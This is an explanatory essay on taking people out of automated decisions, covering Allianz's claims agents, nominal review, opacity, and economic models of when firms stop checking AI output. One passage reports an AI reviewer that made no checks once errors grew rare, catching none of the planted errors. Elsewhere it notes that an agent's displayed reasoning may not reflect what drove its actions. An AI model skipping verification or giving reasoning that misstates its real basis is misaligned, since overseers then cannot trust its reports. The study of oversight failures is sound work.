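# Taking people out of decisions for efficiency and profit, and what opaque machine decisions do to those who built and run them

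## What it means to take people out of a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make choices that people used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, whom to shortlist for a job or when to shut down a chemical plant. Firms and governments adopt it because a machine usually decides faster and more cheaply than a person, and at many tasks more accurately. Older systems followed rules that a programmer wrote, but many recent ones use patterns they learned from data, which makes them more capable but harder to understand. The people who build, own and answer for such a system often cannot explain why it made a particular decision. This makes errors hard to foresee, find and fix, and makes it hard to settle who should answer for them.

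### One claim, four arrangements

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. In its example, a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, AUD 250 worth of food goes bad in the fridge, and the owner files a claim.

Before that, a claims handler checked the policy and the circumstances and decided whether to pay, which could take four days or more because the claims teams were busy with more serious damage. A handler can take a machine's advice and still make the decision. Insurance Copilot, another tool at Allianz, flags things a handler might miss, and the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Decision authority is the right to make that decision, as distinct from the job of giving advice.

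Under the new system, seven AI agents do most of the handler's old work, and a person gives approval. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal someone gave it. One agent plans the workflow. Others monitor data security, check the cover, look up the weather, search for signs of fraud and work out the sum. The last sends a summary of the others' decisions to an employee, who makes the payment decision. The claim reaches that employee less than five minutes after the owner files it.

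The same system could instead pay by itself, while the employee only watches the payments on a screen and can stop one. If the employee is taken away from the screen, no person is present. Simple claims on German pet insurance already work more or less this way. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims went through fully automatic processing in 2025.

All four are ways of staffing a decision loop, the repeated cycle of gathering information, choosing, acting and learning from the result. A machine can take over only some parts of the cycle. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, therefore insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A person is in the loop if they must approve each decision before it takes effect. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself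 while they watch and can step in. People are out of the loop when the machine decides and acts with nobody in a position to stop an individual decision.

Much of this vocabulary comes from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used it to distinguish robots that fire only on a human command, robots that a human can override, and robots that need no human at all. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) sets out the same three positions for civilian work, with health informatics, industrial robots and collision detection as examples. Kaya and Bogers consider leaving people out most appropriate where people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well. A collision system, for example, has to act before a person could approve its decision.

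In everyday use the phrase "human in the loop" is much looser. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions that have merged: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the person's responses also help train the system. Allianz alone uses the phrase for three different arrangements. With Insurance Copilot, it refers to the handlers who make the final call. In the announcement of a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, it refers to employees who take over sensitive or very complex cases. In the company's principles for responsible AI, it refers to people who monitor a system and can correct it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a legal article on military AI, remarks on how reassuring it is to find a human place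 in or on the loop. The phrase is equally reassuring whichever arrangement it describes, even though the arrangements differ a good deal in the protection they give.

### How people leave by degrees

A firm can take people out of a decision without dismissing anyone, by reducing their part in it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who face one permission request after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue, and usage records now give some measure of it.

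Staff may also review only a sample of the machine's decisions. On German pet claims, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, the machine pays within hours and staff regularly check some of the results. This is not obviously worse than having staff approve every claim, because the insurer may learn more about how often the machine errs from a careful look at a few hundred claims than from a glance at all of them. But if a customer's claim falls outside the sample, a person takes over only if the customer complains.

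A changed default is harder to notice. Suppose the spoiled-food payment used to wait until an employee pressed a button, and now goes out after an hour unless the employee objects. The employee has the same screen and can still refuse, but the payment no longer needs their approval. That one setting has moved them from in the loop to on the loop.

The last way to take people out of a decision is to set a threshold that sends only unusual cases to staff. Allianz first said that an employee makes every payment decision in the Australian system and that payouts are "never automated". It later described the oversight as escalating potential rejections to experienced handlers. Both can be true, but if handlers saw only the potential rejections, the AUD 250 claim would be paid without anyone looking at it. There is a decent case for that, since the customer gets the money sooner and the insurer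 risks little on any one claim. But because the machine does the sorting, a claim that it misclassifies with high confidence never reaches a person.

If these changes go far enough, they end in nominal review, in which a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human might as well have been absent. It could cite even an advocate of such weapons, the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

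Real and nominal review can look identical from outside. The employee who approves the spoiled-food claim reads a summary that an AI agent wrote. The review is real if the employee can also open the policy and the weather record, and has a few minutes to do so. An employee who has only the summary can judge only whether it is internally consistent. Approval statistics do not reliably distinguish real from nominal review either. A fall in the rate at which people override what the machine recommended or decided may mean that the machine has improved or that reviewers have stopped disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, which would distinguish between these explanations. They concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results for other purposes.

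A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority may still fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An employer can fix nominal review, which is a fault in job design, by giving reviewers more time and a working "reject" button, but automation bias is a fault in human judgement and may remain unchanged.

### Why nobody may be able to explain the decision

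Suppose the machine turns the claim down and the owner asks why. The machine is opaque if the owner, or anyone else who is affected by it, uses it or is responsible for it, cannot find out. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016).

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The insurer may know exactly what its fraud check looks for but not disclose it, to avoid helping competitors or cheats. Another source is lack of technical knowledge. Even if the insurer published all its code, neither the customer nor most claims handlers could read it. Burrell's third source is the model itself. A system that learned from data may combine so many quantities, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an engineer with full access and training cannot follow how they produced this refusal.

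These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court can order disclosure, and an expert can interpret code for people who cannot read it, but neither helps when the model is too complex even for the expert. Complexity also makes a system opaque to its own creators, who already have access to the code and the training to read it. AI agents add to this opacity. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can be practically impossible to establish why an agent chose one tool or changed its plan, and that the reasoning an agent displays may not be what drove its actions. Allianz and Anthropic are developing systems that log every decision, rationale and data source. These logs should make it far easier to find where a claim went wrong. They would not show whether the logged rationale was the real cause, but researchers can test that.

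"Creators" here covers several groups, and opacity harms each in a different way. Designers can retrain a model that refused a valid claim, but they cannot easily tell whether they removed the cause or only fixed that one case. Without knowing the cause, the firm that deploys the system cannot say whether it has wronged one customer or ten thousand. Officials who answer for results, such as the head of a benefits agency, can still sign a decision letter but cannot give the public the reasons they owe it.

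Human Rights Watch argued that if an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and punishing the robot is impossible. The argument applies only partly to civilian decisions. An insurer can pay what it owes even if no one understands the mistake, but money repairs less when the harm is a prison term or a missed diagnosis.

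### Two early statements of the problem

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1960 paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. It cited a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, too late for their criticism to prevent anything. With this kind of automation, he wrote, designers and operators lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

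An off switch is therefore not enough. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. When a machine works through data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximizes output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

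The bottle factory is a slightly odd example for an argument about speed, since six months is ample time for a person to count bottles. The failure was in the last part of the decision loop, where nobody was learning from the result. The machine was also aiming for output, which was only a stand-in for what the owner wanted. Wiener also concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. The example suggests that slowing machines down would solve only part of the problem.

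Wiener drew on one game program and fables, while Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on control rooms and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She began with the designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. Designers make errors too, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

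Even diligent operators do badly at both monitoring a machine and taking over from it in an emergency. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again in an emergency, when the plant is behaving strangely and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators also lack knowledge of the current situation. Those who ran a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but someone summoned by an alarm has no such time. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

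Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a firm installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, a person has no sound basis for deciding that the computer is wrong. She called checking it "an impossible task". For a person to check the details, the computer would have to use methods and keep to a pace that the person can follow, even where better methods exist. Review therefore reduces performance, and if a firm won't accept that reduction, its reviewer can't actually check the decisions.

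Bainbridge did not oppose automation. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower processes, she recommended that operators have some hands-on control in every shift or practice on simulators. The most successful automated systems might therefore require the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene. Much later, in an article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged the ironies still unresolved.

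Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not describe. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' approval, so when tired people approve carelessly, training can favour whatever is easy to approve, such as confident and skimmable plans. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is already under way. The difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. The paper's evidence that oversight declines comes partly from self-reports and early findings, and the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

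### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models show why a firm might remove people from a decision even when doing so harms others, and under which assumptions that conclusion holds, but they do not measure the size of the effect. Experiments can establish causes because researchers randomly assign who sees the machine's advice. However, most last minutes or hours, and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described takes months or years. Tests of AI models can reveal whether a model's explanation matches what drove its answer, but the results apply only to the models tested, and AI models change quickly.

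Studies of real use have real stakes but usually lack random assignment. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, to compare candidate lists that recruiters made with and without AI recommendations. The recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often based on how hard a job looked, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired.

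Usage records cover far more decisions, but they show only what people clicked, not whether they read anything first. Surveys can cover that, but only as far as people are willing to answer. Case reports from governments and companies trace in detail how a failure happened, which statistics can't do, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are recorded more readily than others. Companies' accounts of their own successes need the same caution. Statutes and judgments establish what a human decision-maker must do, but a rule that a person must review each case can lead either to careful review or to people simply signing off faster.

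## Why a firm hands decisions to a machine: the economic models

### The plain cost comparison

The simplest reason to hand a decision to a machine is cost. An insurer pays a claims handler for every claim. A machine may be expensive to build, but processing one more claim costs very little. It also works through the night and can handle ten thousand claims after a storm about as easily as ten. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) names lower production costs and more consistent output among the reasons organisations adopt AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and says the marginal cost of measurable work (the cost of one more unit) is falling to nearly zero.

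The comparison should also include the cost of mistakes, but a machine that makes more of them than people do can still save a firm money if it is cheap enough. Suppose a handler costs an insurer $6 a claim and gets 3% of claims wrong, the machine costs 10 cents a claim and gets 4% wrong, and a wrong decision costs $100 on average. The total cost is then $9 a claim with the handler and $4.10 with the machine.

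The insurer can also pay a person to check the machine's output. Verification cost is the time and money a person needs to establish that the output is right. If a check costs $2 and catches half the machine's errors, it saves 0.04 × 0.5 × $100 = $2, and the insurer breaks even. If the machine's error rate then halves, the same check still costs $2 but saves only $1. Even a conscientious insurer would then stop checking, and it would be right to, so long as $100 is the full cost of a mistake.

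*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, bases the economic case for automation on the cost of checking an output relative to the cost of producing it. Copying fields out of a form is slow but checking them is quick, so a tool saves money even if a person reviews everything. In work that is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so full review uses up the saving. The firm can then either keep the person doing the work or automate and review less.

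### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that recent AI is a technology of prediction, which they define as using information one has to generate information one lacks. A decision also needs judgement, which they define narrowly as working out what each action would be worth in each situation.

One example is a bank that must approve or refuse a $500 card payment when a machine predicts a 2% chance of fraud. Approving the payment costs the bank $10 on average. If refusing an honest customer costs $15 in lost goodwill, refusal costs $14.70 on average, and the bank should approve. If the lost goodwill is worth only $5, refusal costs $4.90 on average, and the bank should refuse. The prediction is the same in both cases, and someone still has to decide how much the lost goodwill is worth.

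In the formal model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff is higher in some situations and lower in others. She does not know which situations favour the risk until she has spent time thinking about them. Without that thinking, even a perfect forecast of the situation is worth nothing to her, because she would still choose the safe action. But a forecast saves her time, since she only has to think through the situation that is coming. Better prediction therefore makes judgement more valuable over a wide range, except when she judges so quickly that she would have thought through every situation anyway.

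Judgement need not stay with human decision-makers. Once the bank has settled on $15, a programmer can write the number into the system, and no person has to look at the payment. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that this leaves people with the cases that are neither common nor very rare. Firms know the right action in common situations, so they can automate those. In very rare situations nobody knows anything better than a default rule, which a machine can apply as well as anyone. A machine can recognise the cases in between, but nobody has yet worked out the right action for them. Better prediction adds to this middle group, so it can create work for people. It also gives the firm a growing record of their judgements to study and encode.

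The chapter assumes that only people can exercise judgement, which was easier to accept in 2019. Developers now train AI models on what people approve of, which is a rough way of estimating payoffs.

### Who should have the last word

Neither account so far allows for the person making less effort because the machine is there. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) centres on this response. It adapts a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which distinguishes formal decision authority from real authority, held by whoever has the information. In the original model, a boss could put effort into researching the options. Athey and colleagues had an AI do that research for the boss instead.

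In this example, a hiring manager (the human agent) must pick a candidate for a firm (the principal). The firm's favourite is worth B to the firm and βb to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth αB to the firm and b to the manager. The alignment parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1, and when both equal 1, the firm and the manager want the same thing. Hiring nobody is worth zero to both, and a blind pick is worth less.

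At the start, nobody knows which candidate is which. The firm first gives decision authority to either the AI or the manager, and the manager then chooses how hard to work. The AI identifies the candidates with probability E, its capability, and then picks the firm's favourite. The manager identifies them with probability e, the manager's effort, at a personal cost g(e) that rises ever more steeply with effort. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports what it found, and the other decides.

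If the manager has authority, the payoffs are:

- firm: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

The manager who has found a favourite hires that person, and otherwise takes the machine's recommendation if there is one. If the AI has authority, the order reverses:

- firm: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The manager works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. With g′(e) for the cost of that last bit of effort, the conditions are:

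- human authority: (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)
- AI authority: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

A manager with authority over the decision always gains from knowing more, though the gain is smaller when the machine's pick would have been tolerable anyway. When the AI has authority, the manager's knowledge matters only if the machine has found nothing. The manager therefore works at least as hard with authority as without it. In both arrangements, the manager works less as the machine improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling asleep at the wheel. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* later modeled the same tension and tested the model on professional recruiters.

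To illustrate the trade-off, let α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and b = B = 1, and let effort e cost e²/2. Effort is then 1 − 0.5E under human authority and 1 − E under AI authority.

| AI capability E | Effort, human authority | Firm's payoff, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Firm's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.000 | 0.800 | n/a | n/a |
| 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.400 | 0.728 |
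| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.781 | 0.250 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.845 | 0.100 | 0.908 |

Without AI, the firm's payoff is 0.800. A free machine that finds the best candidate 60% of the time leaves the firm worse off, whether the machine or the manager decides, because the manager's lost effort outweighs the machine's help. If the machine decides, the firm gets back to 0.800 only when the machine finds the best candidate 75% of the time. If the manager decides with the machine's advice, the machine has to be right 80% of the time, and at that rate letting it decide gives the firm 0.832. The firm therefore does best without AI until the machine's success rate reaches 75%, and from then on by letting the machine decide. Having the machine recommend and the manager decide is never the best option.

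That last result depends on the values, because human authority with AI advice does best where people working alone often miss things. With b = 1, a manager working alone puts in full effort and misses nothing, so the machine has no gaps to fill. If the manager cares half as much (b = 0.5), effort without AI is 0.5 and the firm gets 0.400. Human authority with AI advice is then the best arrangement at every capability up to two-thirds. At E = 0.6, for example, it gives the firm 0.670, compared with 0.664 under AI authority.

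Readers can try other values with the payoff formulas, but not with the paper's closed-form condition for this family of effort costs. That condition inverts the ratio of the two efforts and would wrongly give AI authority as the better choice at E = 0.6 in the first example.

If E is at least as large as α, the firm always does better giving the AI authority, because the machine's pick is worth more to the firm than anything the manager could be induced to find. A firm also always wants a better machine if α is low, or if the manager's effort falls slowly enough as the machine improves. But even with perfect alignment (α = 1), a firm may be better off with a weaker machine if the better one makes the manager stop looking.

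The model leaves out the manager's salary. At E = 0.9 under AI authority, the manager contributes 0.008 of the firm's 0.908. A firm that had to pay a salary out of that 0.008 would probably not keep the manager for long, who would then go from advising the machine to having no part in the decision.

### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should hold authority and whether the firm wants the best machine it can get.

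Replacement AI is good enough to decide, and the firm keeps improving it until no person is needed. Augmentation AI is weaker and advises a person whose interests align well with the firm's. That person's effort barely drops when the AI improves, so the firm welcomes every improvement here too. Unreliable AI has decision authority, but the firm deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be so that people stay alert for the cases it misses. Antagonistic AI advises a person who has decision authority, and the firm skews its recommendations towards options that person dislikes, so the person works harder to avoid ending up with them.

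In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey illustrates the last type with managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. They are content with an AI that has learned this preference from their past choices, but an AI trained to be fair annoys them, so they read every application to argue for their favourites. They work harder, but the firm gets no closer to fair hiring. If the firm let the AI overrule them, they would stop trying.

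A firm seems unlikely to ask its supplier for a worse model. In the worked example it would have no reason to, because its payoff first falls and then rises with E, so its best choice is either no machine or the best one available. Deliberately choosing a middling machine can make sense only if effort costs have a different shape. There are also cheaper ways to keep people alert, discussed below.

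### Why a better machine makes checking dearer

In the model of Athey and colleagues, the manager makes an effort because he or she has a private stake in the outcome. Most people who check a machine's decisions have no such stake, so the firm has to pay them to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied contracts for this work in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025).

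The core of it takes a few lines. A machine is wrong with probability p. Checking a case costs the worker $1 of effort and always finds the error if there is one. The firm cannot see whether the worker checked, so it pays a bonus R whenever the final result is right. A worker who checks earns R − 1. A worker who waves everything through earns (1 − p)R on average, because the machine is usually right anyway. Checking pays only if R − 1 ≥ (1 − p)R, which simplifies to

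R ≥ 1/p.

The bonus must be at least $20 a case if the machine's error rate is 5%, and at least $1,000 a case if it is 0.1%, for $1 worth of work. A worker who checks gets every case right, so the firm pays the bonus on every case and spends nearly all of the money on answers that the machine would have got right by itself.

A fine would make checking just as attractive at far lower cost. The firm could pay $1 a case and charge the worker $1,000 for each missed error. This is impossible in the models, where pay cannot fall below zero. That assumption is realistic for most employees but less so for professionals who can lose a licence or be sued over a mistake, so the paradox should be weaker for them.

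A firm may drop review because checking isn't worth its cost, or because the firm would have to pay too much to get it done. A check is worth its $1 cost if it prevents more than $1 of expected loss, so at an error rate of p, an error must cost more than 1/p dollars. But the firm has to pay 1/p dollars to get the checking done, so it will do so only if an error costs more than 1/p² dollars. At a 0.1% error rate, review is worthwhile whenever an error costs over $1,000, but the firm will pay for it only if an error costs over $1 million. Between those figures, the firm gives up worthwhile review. From outside, this looks the same as a sensible decision to stop checking a machine that rarely fails.

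According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational firm may respond by delaying advanced AI, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Under the formula, knowing where errors are likely reduces the total bonus. If a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and they could be anywhere, the bonus is $100 per case, or $100,000 in total. If all 10 fall in a known group of 50 cases, the error rate in that group is 20%, so the bonus is $5 per case, or $250 in total.

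*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models the same free-riding in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more to stop the shirking.

Cleverer bonuses help only up to a point. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that with a plain bonus for each right answer, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more elaborate schemes, including spot checks and comparing one worker's answers with another's, they prove a lower minimum that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but still without limit. Suppose a firm pays only if a whole batch of 1,000 cases is right. At a 0.1% error rate, a worker who checks nothing still has a 37% chance of a perfect batch, and a bonus of about $1,580, or $1.58 a case, is enough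 to make checking all 1,000 worthwhile. But if the error rate falls to 0.001%, an unchecked batch is almost always perfect, and the bonus needed goes back up to about $100 a case. The firm also has to find out whether all 1,000 answers were right, which is the job it hired the checker to do.

### Paying for errors caught

All these schemes pay workers for the machine's successes as well as their own. Yin and colleagues avoid this by planting errors, which they call sentinel tasks. The firm makes the machine give a wrong answer in, say, a random 5% of cases and pays the worker $20 for each one corrected. A worker who checks can expect 0.05 × $20 = $1 a case, just enough to cover the effort, while one who doesn't check earns nothing. The firm pays an average of $1 a case plus the cost of preparing the tests, however rare real errors become.

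Paying for each real error caught has a similar effect. At a 0.1% error rate the reward must be $1,000 per catch, but the firm pays it about once in 1,000 cases, so the average is again $1 a case. However, the checker's income becomes unpredictable. A diligent checker could go 3,000 cases without a payment, and anyone who dislikes risk will want more money for the job. The checker also gains by reporting borderline answers as errors, so someone has to judge the reports.

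Yin and colleagues tested planted errors in simulations that estimated a quantity from labelled data. Their method, which also chooses which items to label, cost roughly 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision on a political survey, and about 70% less on protein data. The simulated workers were built to behave as the model assumes, so these results show that the scheme works under that assumption, but not whether real reviewers would behave that way.

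Planted errors also have practical limits. The firm must control the machine's output, but many firms rent their AI from a supplier. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a firm could add cases the AI is known to get wrong, though this changes the mix of cases and can distort the results. The firm must also know the right answer in advance, which is easy for a sum but hard for a parole decision. A planted error must never take effect, so planting one is risky wherever the machine acts at once. With a person on the loop, the error may do damage before anyone can object. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, because workers will learn to look for the fakes if those are easier to spot. Mitchell and colleagues worry that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and this concern is more serious when wages depend on the result.

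A firm might instead have a second machine do the checking, since a machine needs no bonus. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer could look up lines in company accounts, and nine lookups covered everything. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, and it switched from none to all nine at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. It caught every planted error when it made nine lookups and no errors when it made none. The reviewer was following the arithmetic in its prompt, which suggests that a firm that tells an AI reviewer to weigh the cost of checking will get no checking once errors are rare enough. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's, so the second machine could miss what the first one missed.

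The same work gives a rule for the order in which people and machines should decide when they correct each other. Each one's ratio is its chance of fixing an error divided by its chance of introducing a new one, and whoever has the highest ratio should decide last. Given the state of AI in 2025, the work predicted that this would be a human. But a machine would decide last if it spoiled right answers rarely enough to have the highest ratio.

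### When workers decide how much to delegate

In the models so far, the firm chooses how to use the machine, but often the worker does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The paper uses illustrative values to show how the interests of the worker and the institution differ. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12, and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost.

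In one example, a worker is poor at spotting AI errors, and the task takes 2.5 units of effort. Doing it by hand is worth 2.0 to the worker and unchecked delegation is worth 3.1, so the worker delegates. The institution's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker has made no mistake and knows that the AI is less accurate but saves effort.

Huang and colleagues also find that such changes happen suddenly. In their model, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best share is all or nothing. A small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing everything by hand to checking nothing. A manager who watches for a gradual decline in care may see no warning. In the model, people who are good at finding AI errors benefit, and the institution gains from giving them AI.

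In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) examine what happens to the job itself. In their model, careful work always succeeds and adequate work succeeds with probability q. To get careful work, the firm must pay a wage for success of at least the difference in effort cost between careful and adequate work, divided by 1 − q. They assume that AI lowers the effort cost of adequate work more than that of careful work, citing studies in which AI helps most with reaching an acceptable standard. This widens the difference in effort cost and so raises the wage the firm must pay to get careful work.

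Suppose success is worth 20, q is 0.8, careful work costs the worker 4 and adequate work 2, and the worker could get 5.5 elsewhere. The firm pays 10 for careful work and keeps 10. AI then cuts the effort costs to 3.5 and 1. Careful work now requires a wage of 12.5, which would leave the firm 7.5, so the firm does better to accept adequate work for a wage of 6.5 and keep 9.5. The worker's net gain drops from 6 to 5.5. Both sides are worse off even though AI made both kinds of work easier. Refusing to buy AI may not prevent this, because workers can start using it on their own.

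Workers also monitor each other, and Cheng and colleagues show how automation can interfere with that. In their model, three people work in sequence, and each can see whether the one before made an effort. If one shirks, those after shirk too, and this threat keeps everyone working. An AI always works, which is an advantage, but it works even after someone has shirked, which undermines the threat. The firm then has to pay some of the remaining people more. The firm never replaces the middle worker, who passes the information along, and it may leave some of its AI capacity unused.

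### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models take E and p as given, which assumes that everyone knows how good the machine is. A firm using an opaque system may know its average error rate on past cases but not how likely it is to be wrong about the current case, or about a kind of case it has not processed before. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, allow workers to misjudge how good the machine is. When workers overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a larger and more capable AI lowers total output. Better AI still helps when workers underrate it, but more slowly. Correcting workers' beliefs helps most when they overrate the machine, though the firm must know how good the machine is to do this. Qi and Wang also cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it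 is better than they are.

The simpler models also leave out liability and reputation. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) includes them by adding reliability, compliance and reputational risk to the machine's direct cost before comparing it with a person's. In the insurance example, suppose that one automated decision in 10,000 ends in a lawsuit or a scandal that costs $50,000, and that a handler's decisions never do. That adds an average of $5 to the cost of each automated claim, bringing it to $9.10, so the handler is cheaper again at $9. This comparison is difficult to make because a firm can measure wages precisely but can only guess at a one-in-10,000 scandal.

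Most of the models also cover a single period, so nobody in them forgets how to do the work. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, let skill depend on how people work, and find that more AI assistance can then lower productivity. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates what share of cases people must work themselves to stay able to take over from the AI. In its model, people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, the share is 67% when the AI fails half the time and 95% when it fails one time in twenty. For radiology, the paper's own estimates put it at more than nine scans in ten, which would cancel most of the saving.

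That figure depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from confirming a correct answer. If confirming a correct answer taught them as much as catching a wrong one, the share would be 50% at any failure rate. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and a theoretical model cannot determine where.

Finally, the firm in these models counts only its own losses. The $100 in the insurance example is what a wrong decision costs the insurer. If the machine wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer saves money. The customer's loss is an externality, a cost to someone who had no part in the choice to automate.

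## What theory predicts when every firm and institution does it

### Who pays when nobody checks

Suppose reviewing a machine's decisions costs a firm $10 per case and catches every error. Without review, errors do $16 of harm per case on average. The firm bears $4 of this in refunds, fines and lost business. The other $12 falls on people who had no say in the matter, such as customers who never learn that the machine was wrong to refuse them.

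If the firm stops reviewing, it saves $10 and loses $4, so it gains $6. Everyone else loses $12, so society loses $6 overall. This can happen without anyone at the firm being reckless, because the review cost the firm more than it saved. The firm will keep the review only if its share of the $16 total harm is at least $10, or 62.5%.

Opacity helps explain why the firm bears so small a share of the harm. The law may require it to compensate every victim in full, but people who cannot find out why the machine refused them can seldom prove that the refusal was wrong. If one victim in four succeeds, the firm bears 25% of the harm, which is the $4 in the example. Courts could raise the share to 62.5% by awarding successful victims two and a half times their loss. Making decisions easier to explain would also raise it, because more victims could prove their case.

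Now suppose a better machine halves the harm to $8. Dropping the $10 review then benefits society overall as well as the firm, but the victims of the remaining errors are still worse off than they were under review. The firm gains $8 and they lose $6, so it could afford to compensate them, but nothing in the example obliges it to.

A firm that bears a quarter of the harm will review only if the harm exceeds $40 a case, while society gains from review whenever the harm exceeds $10. Requiring review therefore wastes money when the harm is below $10, and letting the firm choose leaves society worse off when the harm is between $10 and $40.

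### A rival that stops checking first

Suppose two firms compete for these cases, each of which costs $30 to handle before review. Both firms review, which raises their costs to $40, and competition keeps the price close to that. Then one firm stops reviewing. Its cost falls to $34, including the harm it bears, and it cuts its price to $36. The other firm's owners would prefer to keep reviewing, but they would lose $4 on every case if they matched that price and lose their customers if they stayed at $40. They can continue only as long as they are willing to accept those losses. Once they stop reviewing too, the price gradually falls towards $34. Buyers then pay $6 less than when both firms reviewed, and the victims bear $12 more.

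A monopolist would also gain $6 by dropping review, so competition does not create the externality. But a firm with rivals usually can't afford to forgo the $6 on principle, as a monopolist can.

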